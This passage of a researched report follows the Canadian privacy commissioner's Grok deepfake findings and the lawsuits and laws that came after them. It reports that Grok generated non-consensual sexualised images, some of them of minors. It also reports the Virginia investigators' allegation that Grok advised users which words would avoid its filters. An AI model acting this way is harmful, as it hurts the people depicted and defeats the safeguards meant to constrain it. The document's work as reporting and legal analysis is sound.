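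X Corp. had assessed Aurora, Grok's earlier image model, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after that model's release and well after the scandal. The delay was serious because Grok Imagine was better than Aurora at preserving the face in a photograph.

The updated version mentions an "incident response protocol" without explaining what it involves. X Corp. cited the events of late December as evidence that the protocol worked. The Office disagreed, and that claim seems hard to reconcile with an incident involving millions of sexualised images.

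xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It explained that @Grok involved no new processing of data, only another way to reach existing services. The Office accepted the technical point but thought @Grok needed its own assessment, because it shows each picture to everyone who can see the thread. For the woman in the picture, that is a very big difference.

xAI had at least considered that someone might use realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But given its existing safeguards, it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. One measure it relied on was a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in. The idea was that abusers would need an account, which xAI could then ban.

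This might work against a few determined offenders, but it did not help on X in January, when the requests came from thousands of people who were already logged in. The Office's main criticism was that xAI had not considered misuse by large numbers of users.

### Eleven days and "approximately half"

X Corp. says it started its crisis protocol on 28 December. The first technical limits came on 8 January for @Grok and 14 January for Standalone Grok, eleven and seventeen days after the protocol started. The companies said they had begun searching for forbidden content immediately, but the Office found the response too slow. The first delay coincides almost exactly with the eleven-day period in which CCDH estimates Grok made three million sexualised images.

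In March, X Corp. told the Office that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It didn't give the starting total. If that total was close to the 6,700 images an hour that Genevieve Oh counted in early January, half would still be about 80,000 a day. If it included only violations that X had confirmed after complaints, the numbers could be very small. By 6 March, X had removed only 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII in response to reports from users in Canada.

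X Corp.'s claim could also understate the improvement, because AI Forensics measured a much steeper fall in the share of @Grok's images with people in minimal attire. The two measures may cover different things, since a bikini picture isn't necessarily a violation. Without a base figure or a definition, the company's claim can't be compared with other measurements.

According to X Corp., the companies' efforts reduced incidents of sexualised deepfakes by 50 per cent. Bryant stated this figure as fact, but the Office did not verify it. Dufresne said of the claimed reduction, "Reducing it by half, to me, is not enough."

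### No figures for Standalone Grok

For Standalone Grok, where xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes, the companies did not offer even a vague percentage.

This gap is probably the most important evidence in the findings for judging WIRED's discovery, because WIRED found its material on Grok.com. Five months after the date xAI gives for blocking sexualised deepfakes there, the company couldn't show the regulator how much, if at all, the block had reduced their number.

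xAI's answer is partly reasonable. An exact count is probably impossible, because xAI would have to know which women are real and whether they agreed.

xAI could estimate how common sexualised deepfakes are on Standalone Grok by drawing a random sample of its images, as CCDH did with public images from X, and having trained reviewers check the sexual ones. The reviewers would also have the user's request and any uploaded photograph, which outsiders never see. If 1 per cent of 20,000 sampled images were sexualised deepfakes, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.86 and 1.14 per cent, leaving aside mistakes by the reviewers. Looking through private creations raises privacy problems, but xAI could start with the pages that users have already shared by link.

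The Office concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that the newer safeguards worked, so it declared the complaint "well-founded" and unresolved. It did not conclude that the safeguards were failing, and WIRED's links can't establish whether they were because the links are undated.

### What the companies accepted and refused

The Office made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Deadline | The companies' response |
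| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products | Six months | Accepted, though they said they already had such processes and were refining them |
| Pay for an independent audit of the safeguards on all three routes, with statistics | Every year until the issue is resolved | Accepted |
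| Document regular, proactive monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and on better reporting and assessment | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports, with statistics and supporting evidence, on their safeguards, removal of forbidden material and progress on the recommendations. The reports will continue until the issue is fully resolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

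They refused only one recommendation, a suspension, which was the only one that would have immediately stopped Grok from making deepfakes. They said their new safeguards meant a suspension wasn't warranted. On Standalone Grok, xAI had closed the Imagine tab to non-paying users and limited how much they could generate in the chat tab. It had also updated its real-time monitoring and begun further proactive checks of social media sites for forbidden content.

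Those checks should have applied to the links from WIRED's investigation that were on X. xAI may have only just started the checks, or they may have missed the links. As xAI described them, they covered social media but, oddly, not the shared pages on its own website.

Dufresne defended the suspension as a way to "press pause, fix the issue" (Canadian Press, quoted in CFJC Today, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). He thought it would give the companies a reason to act quickly. It would also have taken the tool away from everyone who used it for harmless pictures. A narrower pause, on sexual content and on edits to uploaded photographs of people, might have prevented most of the harm with less disruption to harmless uses, but the Office did not propose one.

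### No power to order or fine

"They've not accepted to do this and I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said. Under PIPEDA, the Commissioner can investigate and make recommendations but cannot issue binding orders or fines. CFJC Today reported that he described the companies as collaborative but still in breach of the law, and that there were fewer images on the platform but some were still available.

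If the promised reports don't satisfy the privacy commissioner, his main option is to go to the Federal Court, which he called "lengthy" and "expensive", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He has already had to take Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, to court because it rejected his recommendation that it stop publishing pornographic videos without the consent of everyone in them. He told a parliamentary committee that Canadians remained unprotected in the meantime, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

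Dufresne argued that companies have less incentive to comply without the threat of a financial penalty. The Grok case fits this argument quite well, because the companies agreed to reports and audits but refused the one step that would have cost them much revenue. They added safeguards during the investigation, but Canada doesn't deserve all the credit, because Britain, the European Union and California were also investigating.

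A spokesperson for the opposition Conservatives told the Canadian Press that the government wanted new powers when it wasn't using the laws it already had. This is a little unfair, since the Commissioner is independent of the government and had just done all that the existing law allows without going to court.

### Since June

The companies' three-month update and first quarterly report should have reached the Office around September, and the six-month deadlines fall around 11 December. None of these documents seems to be public, and there are no reports of a completed audit or a court application over Grok. The companies promised to report only to the Office, so the lack of public documents doesn't mean they have broken their commitments. But outsiders can't check whether xAI has found a way to count deepfakes on Standalone Grok.

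Four days after the findings, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's rules for business. The bill would create the powers Dufresne had asked for, including the power to issue binding orders and impose fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of global revenue, CFJC Today reported. But these powers would go to a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. privacylawyer.ca's *PIPEDA Replacement Tabled in House of Commons* (2026) said the bill "completely sidelines" the existing Commissioner.

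Dufresne welcomed the stronger powers but did not say whether he supported the transfer, according to IAPP's *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes*. The transfer could put another body in charge of supervising the companies' promises about Grok.

The new commission might not exist until the autumn of 2028, even if Parliament passes the bill in the spring of 2027. It could take up to 18 months to set up after the bill becomes law, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. Members of Parliament were only beginning to study the bill on 1 December, as Morin (2026) reported in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude*, and two earlier attempts to update the law failed.

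## Lawsuits, regulators and new laws

Canada's privacy commissioner could only recommend changes to Grok, but a court can order them and make the company pay. By late November 2026, more than a dozen people were suing SpaceX over sexual images they say Grok made of them, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). A British MP, the city of Baltimore and the states of Virginia and Oregon have also sued. The article mentions no ruling on the company's liability, so the claims remain allegations.

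The best-known suits concern the images that flooded X around New Year, not the pages WIRED found on Grok.com in June. They are still relevant to the June material because the plaintiffs are asking courts to decide who is responsible when Grok makes a deepfake at a user's request.

### Ashley St. Clair and the San José class action

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions. She asked for damages and for an order to stop Grok making more deepfakes of her. Damages for old images would not prevent new ones like the bikini video that WIRED found in June. xAI moved the case to a federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there.

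The same kind of argument has dominated a class action in California, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Lawyers filed it in a federal court on 23 January and accused xAI of exploiting "the internet’s seemingly insatiable appetite for humiliating non-consensual sexual images", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. They say thousands of women were harmed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*.

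KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes what is apparently the same case, which by the second half of the year had four plaintiffs and was before a judge in San José. A woman from South Carolina says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. A plaintiff from Ohio alleges there were at least six such images in two days, and a man from New Jersey alleges there were two. All three say they reported the images to X. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor.

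xAI has argued mainly about where and when the case should go ahead. Since November 2024, X's terms have told users to sue in northern Texas, a district that does not include the company's own headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping". xAI says the three X users twice clicked a "Got it" button on a notice about the terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI has no screenshots of the sign-up screens. They add that the man from New Jersey joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

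xAI has a reasonable chance of moving at least part of the case, because three judges in the same Californian district have already enforced the Texas clause. But it is hard to see how the clause could bind the fourth plaintiff if she never accepted the terms. Many women in Grok's deepfakes may be in her position, because a user can upload a photograph of someone who has never opened an account with either company.

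xAI also asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, presumably those against the fourth plaintiff's father. The judge has let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, over xAI's objection. That is important in practice, since a woman who had to sue under her own name would draw more people to the images she wants to suppress.

### The Tennessee teenagers and Baltimore

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another class action in March (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They allege that apps run by other companies used Grok's technology to make sexualised deepfakes. If so, people could reach Grok's image generator through those apps as well as through the three routes that xAI says its January block covered. It is unclear whether the block also applied to the apps, and a woman targeted through one of them might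 not know that Grok was involved.

On 24 March the City of Baltimore (2026) filed a complaint against SpaceX, X Corp. and two xAI companies under its consumer protection ordinance. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city accuses xAI of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people while Grok illegally generated sexually explicit images without consent, including images of children. The companies did not immediately comment.

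A consumer case like this is about what a company told its customers, so the woman in a picture doesn't have to come forward and the city doesn't have to find the man who requested it. That avoids two of the biggest obstacles for victims, but the people most harmed aren't the ones bringing the case.

### Jess Asato's case in London

Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, announced in early June that she was suing xAI for invasion of privacy over fake bikini pictures, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She also alleges that Grok generated an abusive video of her. Her claim also draws on data protection law.

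Asato wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from generating more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). In July she asked the High Court to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). If the order protected only Asato, xAI could probably comply by blocking her name and face. To protect women whose names and faces it doesn't know, xAI would need to restrict sexual edits of photographs in general.

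SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, denied liability in a defence it had filed by 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach anyone's right to privacy.

This argument has some force, because a fake nude reveals no real fact about a woman's body, but English courts have not limited privacy to true information. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that the question is whether information is private, not whether it is true. The company could answer that people may believe a false story but will not believe an obvious fake. That answer would be weaker for photorealistic images, and it does not address the distress that Daisy Dixon and other women described, which did not depend on anyone being fooled.

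The argument looks even weaker under data protection law. British law gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would make little sense if inaccurate data weren't personal data. Canada's privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion about deepfakes under Canadian law, although its view doesn't bind an English judge.

If SpaceXSI won on this point, women could perversely have less protection from more absurd or degrading scenes, because those scenes would be more obviously fictitious. One example is a video of a giant holding a half-dressed politician in his fist.

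### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's sexual images. Their attorneys general, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, coordinated the cases and hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

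Both complaints name SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies formerly called xAI. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, a newsletter article, compared them:

| | Virginia | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Circuit Court for the City of Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Main allegations | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances and hid known defects, and offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful |
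| Remedies sought | A court order, restitution for consumers, return of gains, penalties | A permanent court order, return of gains, penalties |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per wilful violation | $25,000 per wilful violation |

Oregon also argues that releasing the tool in that condition was an "unconscionable" practice. This could be the most important difference, because X could not resolve that claim by changing its wording. If a court only orders a company to stop misleading people, the company can comply by promising less, as X had already begun to do in April.

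The attorneys general have focused their cases mainly on children. Rayfield's suit is part of an initiative called Keeping Kids Safe, according to *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026). But both suits also cover non-consensual sexual images of adults, the kind WIRED found.

### The states' evidence

Virginia's most direct evidence comes from the attorney general's investigators. Claims Journal reported that they found Grok moderated images inconsistently and would advise users to avoid the words that triggered its filters. The investigators ran at least some of these tests shortly before the suit, so their findings are the most recent evidence about Grok's safeguards, but they are still one side's allegations. Press accounts of the complaint do not give the number of attempts or the share that produced forbidden images.

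Jones also relies on system prompts that xAI had published, which are standing instructions that guide an AI model's behaviour. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, these prompts instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. A separate filter could still have blocked a bad request, so the prompts don't prove that Grok had no protection. But they suggest that xAI wanted Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt on the requests where doing so was most dangerous.

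Virginia calls X's January statements about its restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent on the standalone app and website. X may have a defence, because its 14 January statement, read strictly, promised little about Grok.com. The court may have to decide whether consumers should have noticed that limit. Much of the press missed it, so it would be rather harsh to expect ordinary users to have noticed it.

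The states also criticise the limit on free image generation. Virginia argues that charging for the feature did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The January restrictions did have some effect, however, because the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply that month.

Oregon says Grok lacked protections that the state considers standard in the industry, including adequate testing before release, filters on requests and images, and independent evaluation. It also cites figures from the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting suspected child exploitation. The two companies together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88 per cent, according to Silverman. The timing fits the scandal, but the rise doesn't measure how much abusive material Grok made, because the total includes X Corp.'s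 reports about its whole social network and companies also file more reports when they look harder.

Oregon also says that xAI submitted more than 135,000 reports from 2025 onwards, but that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. SpaceXSI says it works with the police to pursue abusers. If Oregon's figures are right, that cooperation was much less useful than the number of reports implies.

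OPB reported that both states draw heavily on investigative journalism. Oregon cites tests and investigations after January that found Grok could still generate sexualised images. These may include WIRED's June investigation, but press accounts of the complaints do not establish this. Neither case depends on WIRED's findings, since the central question is what the companies told consumers and whether it was true.

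### How large the penalties could be

The maximum total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 20 wilfully misleading statements, Virginia could collect at most $50,000 and Oregon $500,000, which are small sums for SpaceX. If Virginia's court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The Attorney General of Virginia (2026) says the suit seeks justice for "millions of Virginians" with X accounts, which hints at the larger way of counting violations. Oregon has asked its court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, according to Popular AI, which sounds closer to the smaller way. For Oregon at least, an order to change Grok would probably matter more than the penalty.

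### SpaceX's reply to the states

X's safety team posted a statement on the day of the suits that did not directly address them. It said that people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had deliberately broken the terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that when some succeeded "earlier this year", the company acted promptly to tighten its protections. According to the statement, classifiers now screen every request before Grok generates an image and every result afterwards.

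The evidence from January conflicts with the statement as a general account of what happened, though some users did try to evade the filters. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, and Reuters' reporters got sexualised pictures after openly telling Grok that the person had not agreed. If Virginia's investigators are right that Grok itself suggested ways round its filters, some users did not have to try very hard to evade them. The Canadian regulator also rejected the claim of a prompt response, finding that the companies had acted too slowly.

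The statement says only that the protections "are designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of real people, which could be true even if they often fail. Users' breaches of the terms also don't answer the states' main allegation, which is that the companies gave consumers false assurances. Section 230 should help the companies less against that allegation, because it protects websites from liability for what users post, and X wrote the assurances itself.

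By November, SpaceX was also suing at least two people in the US whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX went public on 12 June, the day after the Canadian findings. In its May filing for potential investors, it disclosed that it had set aside money for possible litigation losses, about $530 million according to press reports. This sum almost certainly covers much more than Grok's deepfakes, though some readers took it as the expected cost of those alone.

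AI Productivity's *SpaceX IPO Filing Names Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Litigation Risk* notes that the filing does not separate Grok's share of the total. The article wrongly treats SpaceX and xAI as separate businesses, so it is not a strong source, but SpaceX's next disclosure supports it. In its first quarterly report, on 4 August, the company said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). The disputes described in the report included content moderation, privacy and patents as well as Grok's deepfakes.

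The lower August figure does not show that the Grok cases had become less serious, because SpaceX may have paid or settled other claims in between, or the two figures may cover different things. A reserve is also not an admission of liability, since a company can expect to pay for a case it still thinks it should win.

### Ofcom, the European Commission and California

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases it can ask a court to block a service in Britain.

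In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Standalone Grok, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. WIRED found most of its material there. Ofcom could look at links that users had posted on X, but Grok.com was largely outside the investigation. The share links might give Ofcom grounds to investigate Grok.com, because they let users show content to one another, and the Act mainly covers services that allow this.

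The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Swift reported that SpaceX still listed content-moderation issues in Europe among its legal challenges in August. Like Ofcom's investigation, the Commission's centres on X, so it has the same weakness regarding Grok.com.

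California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January and within a week, on 16 January, sent xAI a letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of such images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Such a letter threatens a lawsuit but is not a court order. When Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later, Barmann had seen no public update from Bonta.

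### The British offence

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Sharing such images was already illegal. The new offence, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, applies even if the user never shares the image, so it is one of the few laws that cover private generation on Grok.com.

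The offence covers only images that look like a photograph or film, so it would not cover the plainly animated items that WIRED found. A person wearing only underwear can count as being in an intimate state, which makes the British definition broader than the one in the American Take It Down Act. It is less clear whether bikini pictures qualify.

The offence is aimed mainly at the person who makes or requests the image, which is consistent with the view in SpaceX's November statement that the individuals responsible belong in court. But the police cannot investigate a private image until they learn it exists, and often only the user and xAI will know.

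### The EU ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems for nudification, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the EU's AI Act in July through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

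The most obvious targets of the EU ban are apps that exist to undress people. Grok Imagine is a harder case, because people use it for many other things and SpaceXSI's rules forbid nudifying real people. The quality of its safeguards should matter a great deal, so the company would need better evidence than it gave Canada, where it could not produce figures for Standalone Grok. The ban came too late to cover the images WIRED found in June, but it applies to what Grok does in the EU now.

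### The DEFIANCE Act

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has sponsored the DEFIANCE Act, an American bill that would let people in her position sue. The Senate passed it unanimously in January, during the scandal. Under the Senate's version, a person could claim $150,000 from someone who knowingly shares a sexual deepfake of her without consent, or makes one in order to share it. The amount would rise to $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault.

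This would fill a gap in the Take It Down Act, which gives victims no express right to sue. A fixed sum would also help because it is very difficult to put a price on humiliation or a lost job.

The bill would be less useful against much of the June material because it builds on the same federal definition of an intimate image as the Take It Down Act, which probably excludes most of the clothed captivity videos. A woman would also have to find out who made the deepfake, and might need a court to order xAI to identify the user. It is much less certain whether she could sue xAI itself for generating the image.
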